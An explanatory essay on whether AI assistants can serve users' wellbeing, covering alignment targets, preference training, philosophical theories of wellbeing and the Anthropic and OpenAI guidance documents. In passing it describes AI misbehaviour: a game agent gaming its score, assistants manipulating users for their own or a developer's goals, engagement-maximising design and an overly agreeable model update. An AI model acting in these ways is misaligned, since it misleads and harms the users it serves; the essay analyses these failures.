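# Can AI assistants that model their users' wellbeing act in their interests?

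## What does it mean for an assistant to act in a user's interests?

An AI assistant is a computer system that talks with a person in ordinary language and does things for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length study written mostly by staff at Google and Google DeepMind. It defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out series of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in the way the user expects. In the study's example, a user asks for a restaurant table, and the assistant asks what food they like, checks their calendar, searches the web, offers some options and fills in the booking form. The user sets the goal and the assistant has some freedom over the means. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues call this bounded autonomy.

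Gabriel and colleagues deliberately left the user's good out of this definition, because reasonable people disagree about which goals an assistant should pursue. An assistant can therefore perform its function perfectly and still leave its user worse off. Whether it acts in the user's interests, meaning whatever promotes their wellbeing, is a separate question.

That question hardly matters for a restaurant booking, since a poor choice spoils only one evening. It matters more for larger goals. Gabriel and colleagues also describe assistants that would further a person's long-term aims. For instance, an assistant that knows its user wants to run faster over long distances might suggest routes and take this goal into account when the user asks about food.

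Suppose Maya, a 34-year-old user, has an offer of a better-paid job in a city far from her friends and her ailing father. She tells her assistant that she wants a higher income and asks it to plan her year.

Maya's request leaves most of the plan open, including whether the year should begin with accepting the offer and how a weekend with her father weighs against a weekend course that would raise her salary. Any plan implies an answer to these questions. An assistant that simply maximises her pay is not neutral, because it treats income as the measure of her year. Asking Maya to rank her priorities first is probably wiser, but that also assumes that her considered ranking is a good guide to what is good for her. Gabriel and colleagues similarly argue that every metric of wellbeing rests on assumptions about what wellbeing is, so developers should state theirs openly.

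### How many people ask for this kind of help

Requests like Maya's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified about 38,000 of these, roughly 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?") rather than for facts or general opinions. Four domains made up 76% of this group: health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Maya's question belongs to at least three of these domains, and the study would have counted it under whichever seemed most prominent.

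Claude's users are not representative of the public, and the classifier was itself a Claude model that can make mistakes. The transcripts also don't show whether anyone followed the advice. They do give some idea of how much the advice can matter, since some people told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

OpenAI's ChatGPT has many more users, with 700 million a week in July 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classed about 49% of its messages as "asking", meaning seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but users were sending 18 billion messages a week, so that share amounts to about 340 million messages weekly.

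Surveys show the same habit. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 20% had ever used chatbots for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness (presumably with some overlap), and 10% for emotional support or advice. Overall, 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of the eight health and medical reasons Pew asked about.

### Five things an assistant could serve

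Suppose a developer sincerely wants its assistant to do right by Maya. What should the assistant aim at? Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated several targets that researchers had tended to run together. Five of them concern the user directly:

- **Instructions:** the assistant does what the user tells it to do.
- **Intentions:** it does what the user meant.
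- **Revealed preferences:** it does what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer.
- **Informed preferences:** it does what the user would want if they were rational and knew the facts.
- **Interests:** it does what is best for the user, objectively speaking.

Much of the time all five recommend the same action, which is why the differences are easy to miss.

Instructions can fail to capture what a person intends. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Researchers trained a software agent to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant that took Maya's "higher income" just as literally could fill her evenings with a second job.

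Understanding what she meant avoids that, but people's conduct often doesn't match their intentions. Maya may sincerely intend to earn more and yet have turned down overtime for three years to spend Saturdays with her father. The assistant could go by her behaviour instead, since the data already exist and nobody has to answer questions. But behaviour is ambiguous. Gabriel cites a machine learning result, known as degeneracy, that any observed behaviour would be the best choice under a large set of goals. Maya's Saturdays fit devotion to her father, guilt, or a dislike of her job about equally well. Past choices are also evidence only about situations a person has actually faced, and Maya has never before had to decide whether to leave.

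A follow-up question can sometimes reveal more about what a user wants than a long record of their choices. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 Claude users about their hopes for the technology. Many began with productivity, but a good number of them turned out to want something else when asked what greater productivity would make possible. For example, a wish to automate email became a wish for more time with family. An assistant that relied on the first answer would have planned for the wrong thing. However, the findings are people's own accounts, sorted by a model, so they show what people say they want on reflection, not what would make their lives better.

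Revealed and informed preferences differ when people choose badly by their own standards. Gabriel lists as causes ignorance of the consequences, addiction, and a habit of giving the near future far too much weight over the distant one. If rent in the new city would use up Maya's raise and she has not looked it up, an assistant serving her informed preferences plans as though she knew this. To do so, it must estimate a choice that nobody has made. Another difficulty, which Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people who have had few opportunities may come to want little because they have adjusted to what they could get. More information would correct some of these preferences but not others.

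The last gap, between informed preferences and interests, is the most contested. Someone might devote their life to counting the blades of grass in a field, ruining their health and friendships, even though they know every relevant fact and reason without error about how to count faster. Gabriel attributes to David Hume the view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end. An assistant serving this person's informed preferences would help them count, while one serving their interests would hesitate. But whether this example shows a gap depends on what wellbeing is. Anyone who holds that a good life consists in getting what one would want when fully informed will say that the counter is living well.

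Gabriel sees considerable merit in interests as a target. Even if people argue about the rest of wellbeing, most accept some core elements, such as health, security and close relationships, and an assistant that served them would not help its user with self-harm. But interests are not enough on their own, because stealing may be in a person's interest even if they have no right to steal. Gabriel therefore adds a sixth target, values, under which the assistant does what it morally ought to do.

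Maya is mostly choosing among goods of her own, so a more pressing worry for her is that an assistant devoted to her interests might take over. Gabriel and colleagues ask how people in the care of benevolent assistants could be sure that they still controlled their own lives. They tentatively propose that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits them, at their request and in the manner they expect. An assistant that quietly rebuilt Maya's year around her father would fail this test, even if it were right about what she needed, though the test would allow an assistant to ask her about him.

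*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a way to reconcile these targets. People construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about these and can stand in for them, but an AI system should not ultimately aim at preferences. On this view, Maya's words and her Saturdays are both evidence, of uneven quality, and neither should be treated as conclusive.

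### How preference training works

Developers cannot write any of these targets directly into a model, so they train it, usually in two stages, which Chatterji and colleagues outline. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a sentence convincingly but has no particular tendency to help anyone. In post-training, the developer teaches it to produce good responses.

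Preference training is a large part of the second stage. People rate the assistant's responses, often by choosing the better of two. The developer uses those ratings to train a separate model, called a reward model, that scores new responses. The assistant then produces many more responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

A model can also replace the human raters and grade responses against written rules. For example, in its work on relationship advice, Anthropic built artificial scenarios in which a user pushes back against what Claude has told them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

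In the case of Maya's plan, a person or a program grades the response on the day it appears. The grader is almost certainly not Maya and never learns how her year went. The grade is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for wellbeing, and training pushes the assistant towards whatever earns a good grade. Gabriel and colleagues add that raters may be quite unlike the people the model later serves, and that averaging their ratings removes the disagreements between them. Written rules help in one respect, since they can require the grader to consider a user's long-term good, which a hurried rater may overlook, but even with excellent rules the grader can judge only the text.

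### Four parties and eight ways to fail

The company that built Maya's assistant has to earn money from it, and her father, her employer and many strangers live with the results of what it does. Gabriel and colleagues therefore describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it does harm that benefits none of them, and they list eight such failures.

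| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | Its manipulation of users spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user gains the means to dominate other people |
| Developer | User | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The product makes money and weakens valuable institutions |
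| Society | User | It restricts the user too far for a collective goal such as national security |
| Nobody | User | It breaks in a way that hurts the user |
| Nobody | Society | It is unfair, or has destructive social consequences |

Gabriel and colleagues discuss two pairings that they left off the list because the moral objection to them is weaker. An assistant might favour the user in a way that harms the developer, for example through privacy protections so strong that the company loses valuable data. Such an assistant could fail commercially and still be aligned. A user might also use the assistant for a purpose other than the one it is trying to promote. This does not matter morally as long as the assistant has no moral standing and the use does not harm society.

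Two rows of the table are most relevant to Maya. In one, the assistant puts its developer's interests ahead of hers. For example, the company profits from frequent use, and the assistant gives her a plan full of daily check-ins with itself when she would do better to ring her friends. Gabriel and colleagues point to technologies that already maximise engagement even when this harms users' wellbeing, and they expect commercial pressure to favour assistants that people like over assistants that are good for them. The other row is harm that benefits nobody, which can happen without a commercial motive. For example, the assistant treats "higher income" as all that Maya wants, and she moves and misses most of her father's last year, while the company gains nothing. Gabriel and colleagues include accidents in this category, along with slow damage such as the loss of skills that people stop practising.

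Maya might not be able to tell the two failures apart, since a cheerful plan to take the job could come from a revenue target or from an honest misreading. But they need different remedies. Changing how the company earns its money won't correct an assistant's misunderstanding of her. And if the company profits from her dependence, a better understanding of her could leave her worse off, because knowing what she needs also means knowing what would keep her coming back.

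Both diagnoses assume that someone can tell when Maya has lost out. Gabriel and colleagues object that an influential formula for assistants, that they should be helpful, honest and harmless, rests on human interests but leaves "interest" undefined and overlooks that a person's interests often conflict. Someone may, for example, have wishes that are incompatible with their long-term health. The salary, the friends and the months with her father are all good for Maya, but she cannot have all of them this year. To judge which loss would be greater, an assistant needs some account of what makes a life go well, whether that is pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of things worth having.

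## What makes a life go well, and how would each answer change the advice?

Money is good for Maya because it gets her a flat, dental care and a train ticket to see her father. Some of these are useful for getting other things, but eventually there must be things that are good for her in themselves, which philosophers call her wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions a choice almost identical to hers, a highly paid job many miles from friends and family, as evidence that people weigh such goods against each other.

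Most philosophers now sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory, as Derek Parfit did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). People who agree that Maya's evenings with her friends are good for her can still disagree about why. A hedonist thinks it is because she enjoys them, a desire theorist because she wants them, and an objective list theorist because friendship is worth having whatever she feels about it. The disagreement makes a practical difference only when what she enjoys, what she wants and what is worth having would lead to different plans.

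### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone who thinks pleasure is good because it fulfils human nature accepts the first claim but not the second. "Pleasure" here means any agreeable experience, including pride at a daughter's graduation. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its simplest form. He measured each experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is, so that in principle one could add up the value of all the experiences in a life.

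The case for hedonism is that it is hard to see how something could be good or bad for a person who never feels its effects. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) adds that agony is bad primarily because of how it feels.

Pleasure is harder to define. Quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy don't seem to share any one sensation. Parfit suggested that they are all pleasures because the person wants them while having them. In support, he noted that patients given some painkillers report the same sensation but no longer mind it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused such drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this version of hedonism, the torment was better for him, although calling it more pleasant would be odd. Hedonism then comes close to desire theory, except that only desires about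 one's own experiences count.

The best-known objection to the view that only experience matters is a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you don't know you are in the tank. If only experience mattered, plugging in for life would be an excellent choice. Nozick thought people would refuse, because they want to do things and not merely seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

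In a later version, from 1989, he described someone who is delighted with life and never finds out that their critics mock them behind their back, their partner has secret affairs and their children detest them. Few parents would wish this on a child. This case is harder for hedonists to answer, because they can't attribute the reaction to squeamishness about tanks and electrodes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, hedonists do best to admit that the intuition is strong and then explain it away. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, since nobody can become absorbed in a game while checking how much fun it is. They will probably get more pleasure if they believe that novels and friendships matter for their own sake. So we should expect people to recoil from the machine even if hedonism is true. This weakens the intuition as evidence, but it gives no reason to think that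 the deceived parent's life is going well. The encyclopedia calls the debate a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism after only briefly considering the machine.

Another problem for Bentham is that if pleasures simply add up, a long enough life as an oyster, with only very faint pleasure, is better than eighty years as a human. John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are of higher quality, so no amount of the lower kind could outweigh them. Critics suspect that this ranks pleasures by something other than how pleasant they are.

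Another option is to accept that the life with the greater total wellbeing is better. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends this for a similar case of Parfit's. A life of a hundred years looks better than one of fifty superb years if each year is 95% as good. Each such step doubles the length of the life and multiplies the yearly quality by 0.95, so the total grows by a factor of 1.9. After about ninety steps, each year is only 1% as good as at the start. If every life in the series is better than the one before, the very long, drab life is better than the short, splendid one, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step made the life worse.

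### Desire theory

According to desire theory, a life goes best for someone when it best fulfils their desires over its whole length. A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants actually happens, even if they feel no satisfaction. If Maya wants her father's operation to succeed, its success fulfils her desire whether or not anyone tells her. This is how the theory handles the experience machine, because a person who wants to write a novel and only seems to write one has not got what they wanted.

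Much of the theory's appeal is that it lets each person decide what counts as success in their own life. It also suited economists, who found pleasure hard to measure but could observe what people chose.

Parfit's first counterexample is to the view that fulfilling any of a person's desires makes that person's life better. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. On this view the recovery was good for Parfit, which he found implausible. (In the main text of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sets a similar meeting on a train.)

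His remedy was to count only desires about one's own life, which he illustrated with the case of an exiled father. On this view, if an avalanche kills one of the children and the father never learns of it, his own life does not go worse. But if the children's lives fail because of mistakes he made in raising them, his life does go worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent. By the same test, Maya's wish that her father be comfortable does not bear on her own wellbeing, while her wish to be a good daughter does. Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much. A fan's wish that the team win is not about the fan's own life, yet a win seems to be good for the fan.

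On the simplest version of the theory, each fulfilled desire adds to a person's score and each frustrated one subtracts from it, in proportion to its strength. In Parfit's addiction case, a person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for a drug that is always free and available. Injecting it brings no pleasure, but going without it soon becomes very painful, and the person would rather not be an addict. If the morning desire has a strength of 9 and the wish to be free of the habit has a strength of 3, each day adds 6 points, or about 2,200 a year. This version of the theory therefore implies that whoever got the person addicted benefited them.

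To avoid this, Parfit proposed counting only global desires, meaning desires about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global desire is not to be an addict. Heathwood thinks the example fails because, on Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that someone strongly wants while having it is pleasant, so the injection must be pleasant rather than neutral. Since it is also harmless and always available, it resembles morning coffee, and the example persuades mainly because of the word "addiction". This is a good reply, but it depends on Parfit's account of pleasure being right.

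Global desires can also rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who began training as a monk very young and can now either stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives are like, so he stays, though he might be better off outside. Cases like his lead to informed desire theories, which count only informed preferences.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives an influential account of what is good for a person. Railton imagines a person, A, and an idealized version, A+, who has complete knowledge, a vivid imagination and faultless reasoning about means. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to step into A's shoes. What A+ wants for A+ would be the wrong test, because A+ has no use for more information but might well want A to get some. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller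 who feels ill and homesick, craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, and so would want him to want clear fluids.

This works well for milk but less well for whole lives. Connie Rosati raised two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. First, a fully informed adviser may have changed so much that the original person has no reason to care what the adviser wants. For example, the adviser needs empathy to grasp how much tactless remarks hurt friends, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by the advice. Second, Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of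 Well-Being*, also concluded that the approach is unworkable.

Norlin replies that these objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. It could instead mean everything the person is capable of knowing. But the monk's case may then become a problem again, if he is incapable of imagining life in a garden. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) raises another problem, that knowledge and reasoning don't guarantee that the adviser wishes the person well. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what promotes someone's wellbeing, and wellbeing is what the theory is meant to define.

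Even if all this could be fixed, preference theories would still face John Rawls's example of the grass-counter. In the encyclopedia's version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who most wants to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting is the best life for her, provided she isn't neurotic. Parfit thought it inadequate to reply that no real person is like this and so the theory never goes wrong in practice. Anyone who admits that the imagined counter's preference could be bad for her has already given up the claim that preference is what makes things good.

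### Objective list theory

Objective list theorists think that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. The chapter *Well-Being*, in a Cambridge University Press book on bioethics, lists the good things as autonomous living, deep personal relationships, understanding, aesthetic enrichment, accomplishment, enjoyment and health.

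The strongest argument for a list theory is that people seem to want some things because they are good, rather than the reverse. Most people, if asked why they don't want to be deceived, will say that being deceived is bad, not that their wanting to avoid it makes it bad. A list theorist can take that answer at face value. The theory also gives the expected answers about the happy dupe and the grass-counter without appealing to ideal advisers.

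The hardest case for this view is a good that the person doesn't care about. In the bioethics chapter, a man called Tushar understands what accomplishment is but isn't drawn to it. He picks several worthwhile goals, achieves them and is unimpressed. It is hard to believe that accomplishing more would be good for him, particularly if it made him less happy. Railton held that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware.

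A list theorist can deny this. Sarch (2010) rejects five arguments that Rosati gave for a related principle, that nothing can be good for a person who is incapable of caring about it. Parfit offered a compromise, now called a hybrid theory. On this view, what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love or rational activity while strongly wanting those same things. Tushar's achievements then do little for him, and the grass-counter gains little from contentment, because each has only half of what a good life needs. The compromise fits both cases, though some philosophers will think it undervalues harmless pleasures in trivial things.

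The other common objection is that the list may reflect the tastes of whoever writes it. Philosophers draw it up by reflective judgement, testing general principles against particular cases until the two fit, and a professor who does this may well put knowledge and the contemplation of beauty near the top. But hedonists and desire theorists also have to rely on this method, though they end up with only one item. Accepting a list also doesn't by itself justify imposing it on anyone. A person could believe that opera is good for everybody and that nobody should be forced to attend, and the list can include autonomy as a good in its own right.

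List theorists have more trouble weighing goods against each other. T. M. Scanlon counts success in one's rational aims and personal relations among the things that make a life better, but he doubts that any theory could settle how such goods compare, because so much depends on context. If he is right, a list can show Maya what she stands to lose but not which loss is greater.

### Satisfaction, authenticity and human nature

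Some views fit the three-way division less neatly. Social scientists often measure life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. As a theory of wellbeing, it resembles a global desire theory, since people are presumably satisfied when their lives match what they want from them. Life satisfaction differs from mood, and the Happier Lives Institute reports that a high income raises it more than day-to-day happiness. The institute also notes two problems with equating wellbeing with life satisfaction. People could improve their lives just by adopting aims that are easy to meet, such as having hair. Dogs would also have no wellbeing, because they have no view of their lives as a whole.

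Sumner (1996) describes a broad family of theories on which a person's life goes well when they experience it as agreeable or satisfying. His own view, authentic happiness, also requires the satisfaction to be informed, which excludes someone who is happy because they have been deceived. It must also be autonomous, reflecting the person's own standards and not someone else's manipulation.

Perfectionists explain wellbeing by human nature. On this view, associated with Aristotle and more recently with Thomas Hurka, knowledge is good for people because acquiring it perfects that nature. Philippa Foot compared this to what makes a cactus flourish. One objection is that someone can be an excellent example of a human being and still be miserable. Daniel Haybron's nature-fulfilment view partly avoids this objection by appealing to the individual's nature instead of the species', including what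 makes that particular person happy. A solitary person and a gregarious one can then need quite different lives, even if both belong to a sociable species.

### Wants that change to fit the life

After enough years, a political prisoner may lose hope of freedom and then stop wanting it, yet release would still seem to be good for her. The bioethics chapter uses this example to illustrate Amartya Sen's worry that people adjust their wants to what they can get. Wants that have shrunk in this way are usually called adaptive preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has also developed the idea, especially for women whose societies offer them little.

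Such cases are strong objections to life satisfaction and simple desire theories. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, a jailer can improve a prisoner's life either by opening the door or by waiting until she no longer minds that it is shut. Hedonists have a slightly better reply, because confinement usually keeps hurting long after a prisoner has given up hope. But if she really is content, they must count all of that contentment as wellbeing.

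Informed desire theorists can discount wants that deprivation has dampened, but they must then explain what is wrong with those wants. Ignorance explained the monk's case, but it may not explain the prisoner's, since she may remember freedom well. If the theorist corrects her desires because freedom is good for her, the theorist is treating freedom as good whether or not she wants it, as an objective list theory does. Sen and Nussbaum come close to accepting such a list, though its items are capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be.

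Adaptation can be sensible, as when a runner ruins a knee and comes to love swimming. The swimmer seems to differ from the prisoner because the swimmer's new life is decent, and that judgement about value can't come from the person's desires.

Heathwood imagines a more extreme version. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with a career you have no interest in and friends you don't want, and to give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of it. You would have far more fulfilled desires than you do now. Heathwood accepts that you would be better off, but says he wouldn't go, and concludes that declining the better life need not be irrational.

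An ordinary move to a new place is a little like taking the pill. If Maya goes, she will probably make friends, get used to the place and be glad she went. If she stays, she may be just as glad she stayed. Parfit noticed that this gladness can't show which choice is better, because it would make each choice better than the other. He proposed comparing how glad the person would be in each case. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers the opposite case, in which someone will prefer being single if married and being married if single.

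### Maya's year under each theory

To see how the theories change the advice, hold the facts fixed. Suppose Maya could know the following.

| Fact | For a hedonist | For a desire theorist | For a list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends are the happiest part of her week | A strong reason to stay | A reason to stay, but she wants the job more | A reason to stay, since friendship is a good |
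| Saturdays with her father leave her sad and tired, and she goes out of duty | A reason to go less often | A weak reason to stay | A strong reason to stay, since he may not live another year |
| She has wanted for ten years to run a team, and would still want to if she knew about the long hours | No reason in itself, and the hours would lower her mood | The strongest reason to move | A reason to move, since accomplishment is a good |
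| The job pays more | Matters only through how she feels | Matters as far as she wants what it buys | Matters only as a means |

A hedonist would advise her to turn the job down for the sake of her friends, and perhaps to pay someone to sit with her father on alternate Saturdays. A desire theorist would advise her to take the job. A list theorist who gives close relationships more weight than career success would advise her to stay for her father's sake and spend every Saturday with him, whether or not the visits make her sad.

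None of these verdicts is very secure. Suppose moving to the new city would lower her mood by one point on a ten-point scale in the first year, then raise it by half a point in every year after that. She would be behind after one year, level after three and ahead from then on. A hedonist who cares about her whole life would then advise her to move, even though she asked only for a plan for the year. The desire theorist's advice could change too. If she would spend most evenings in the new city badly wanting to be with her old friends, and each of those desires counts separately, together they might outweigh her single large ambition. A list theorist who ranked accomplishment first would advise her to move.

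The theories also disagree about whether something Maya never finds out can be bad for her. Suppose she moves and her father is lonely, but he tells her on the phone every week that he is fine, and she never learns otherwise. On hedonism, this is bad for him but not for her. On Parfit's version of desire theory, it is bad for her if she wanted to be a good daughter and, without knowing it, was not. On an objective list that includes honest relationships, it is bad for her whatever she wanted. If his carer told an assistant the truth, the assistant would have no hedonistic reason to tell Maya for her own sake, unless the news would make her happier in the end.

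### Where the theories agree

For most people, the theories give similar answers. According to Heathwood, this is because the items on objective lists tend to be things people want and enjoy anyway. Philosophers therefore need imagined cases, such as grass-counters and experience machines, to tell the theories apart. Pain is bad by definition on hedonism, bad on desire theory because people want it to stop, and bad on any plausible list. The case for health and close relationships is almost as strong on all three theories, since they are pleasant, nearly everyone wants them and they appear on most lists. Whichever theory is right, Maya should find out the rent before she signs anything, get enough sleep and keep in touch with the people she loves.

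How much further the theories differ in practice is partly an empirical question, and the Happier Lives Institute considers current knowledge of it far from complete. The theories disagree most clearly about things people never feel, things they don't want, and contentment with very little.

A more common difficulty is that the same things can be good according to all three theories but rank differently in each. An assistant would still have to decide what to do when the theories disagree, but each theory at least makes clear what the assistant would need to ask her. A hedonist would ask how her Saturdays feel, a desire theorist whether she would still want the job if she knew what it was like, and a list theorist how long her father is likely to live.

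## Which theory of wellbeing do today's assistants rely on?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has endorsed hedonism, desire theory or an objective list, so nobody can look up which of those questions Maya's assistant should ask her. The assistant will still lean toward some theory, partly because of the score it is trained to increase and partly because of the documents in which the companies describe how an assistant should treat its users. Tests that grade assistants on human flourishing rely on a view of the good life that differs from the views implied by the score and the documents.

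### The score that training pushes up

Preference training has to turn people's choices between replies into a number for each reply. The standard way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things from head-to-head comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies to the same request. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

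Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 point gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers know which replies the raters chose, and a program searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a cheerful plan for taking the job to a reply that first asks Maya about her father. The best-fitting lead for the cheerful plan is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, and the assistant learns to write cheerful plans.

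The formula contains no term for wellbeing. An assistant built purely for its users' good would be trained to raise their wellbeing, whereas this training raises r, so we can ask which theory of wellbeing would make r the right thing to raise. The closest is desire theory, since a reply scores well when people choose it, but r fits only a very crude version. The desire is a rater's rather than Maya's, it is about a piece of text rather than her life, and it need only last as long as the rating takes. The score is not restricted to global desires, as in Parfit's version, or based on what a fully informed adviser would want, as in Railton's.

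It also measures strength oddly. Most desire theories give more weight to stronger desires, but here the size of the lead reflects how reliably raters make the same choice, not how strongly they care about it. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer the warmer of two greetings, but only 55 of 100 prefer the budget that includes Maya's new rent, because most don't notice that the other budget omits it. The first lead is about 2.2 and the second about 0.2, so the greeting counts for about eleven times as much as the rent.

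The scores also have no zero point. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every reply to Maya's request would change none of the probabilities. A high score means that raters would choose a reply over the alternatives, so the top reply can still be bad advice if all the others are bad too. For the same reason, the comparisons can't show whether a reply to Maya did more good than a reply to someone else, or than a reply to Maya a year later. So nobody can meaningfully add up r over Maya's life in the way Bentham hoped to add up pleasures.

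A defender of preference training could answer that these problems come from the question put to the raters, not from the formula. If a developer asks raters which reply would leave the user better off in ten years, r records their guesses about that, and raters who were all hedonists would produce a hedonist score. This is a good answer, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes preference-based methods as indifferent to any particular value system. The answer moves the theory of wellbeing from the formula to the instructions for whoever does the grading.

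Developers have seen the weakness of relying on momentary approval. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes an update that made the model too agreeable, so that it sometimes wrote what sounded nice instead of what helped. The company withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and began work on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer at the time. Anthropic, as described earlier, had a copy of Claude grade relationship advice against a written constitution. The theory of wellbeing then depends on what OpenAI means by "useful" or on what Anthropic wrote in the constitution.

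### What the developers have written

Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) address it mainly to Claude and describe it as the final authority on the character they hope Claude will have. OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), is meant mainly for human readers. The passages below come from its October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the assistant can do.

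| Who | What the assistant or product should do | Closest theory | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Any of them | What flourishing is |
| Askell and colleagues | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Informed desire theory | How much reflection, and with which facts |
| Askell and colleagues | Leave people feeling better off | Hedonism or life satisfaction | Whether the feeling must be well founded |
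| Askell and colleagues | Show care through honesty, human connection and support for growth | Objective list theory | Which matters more when they conflict |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Presume a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness and truth | Desire theory | What evidence would overturn the presumption |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Never undermine the user's capacity or desire for human relationships | Objective list theory | Which relationships are meaningful |
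| OpenAI, on ChatGPT | Help people thrive in all the ways they want | Desire theory | What to do when wants conflict |

Anthropic's document lists wellbeing as one of five things Claude should attend to when it helps someone. The others are the person's immediate request, their deeper goals, the unstated standards a reply should meet, and their autonomy. In the document's modest example of attending to wellbeing, a user mentions that their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

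Askell and colleagues want Claude to serve people's long-term good without imposing its own idea of what that is, so they ask it to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. According to this wisdom, flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive, while moralizing and paternalism are disrespectful. This looks like an objective list, but most of its entries are ways of treating people, so it helps Claude decide how to talk to Maya much more than it helps Claude judge whether she would be better off moving.

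The passages can also conflict with each other. Suppose Maya starts talking through every decision with Claude instead of her friends, who get upset when she mentions leaving. She has thought about this and is happy with it, so her reliance is acceptable under the reflection test, but the standard of encouraging genuine connection would have Claude nudge her back towards her friends. Under the constitution, Claude should provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. That is sensible when Maya can have both, but it gives little help if she would rather not have her friends' opinions at all.

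Together, though, the passages exclude some theories. If feeling better off were all that mattered, Claude could tell Maya a comforting falsehood whenever she was unlikely to find out, but Anthropic's emphasis on honesty forbids this. The prohibition may rest on ethics more than on her wellbeing, but an assistant that followed the constitution still wouldn't behave like a pure hedonist.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats its list of goods differently. The assistant should presume that users want truth, kindness and self-actualization a little, unless there is evidence to the contrary, and this presumption must never override an instruction. The Model Spec does not present these things as good for people regardless of what they want. If Maya writes that she has no interest in personal growth this year and just wants the money, the assistant should stop presuming that she wants self-actualization.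 An objective list theorist would still count it as good for her, though they might not mention it.

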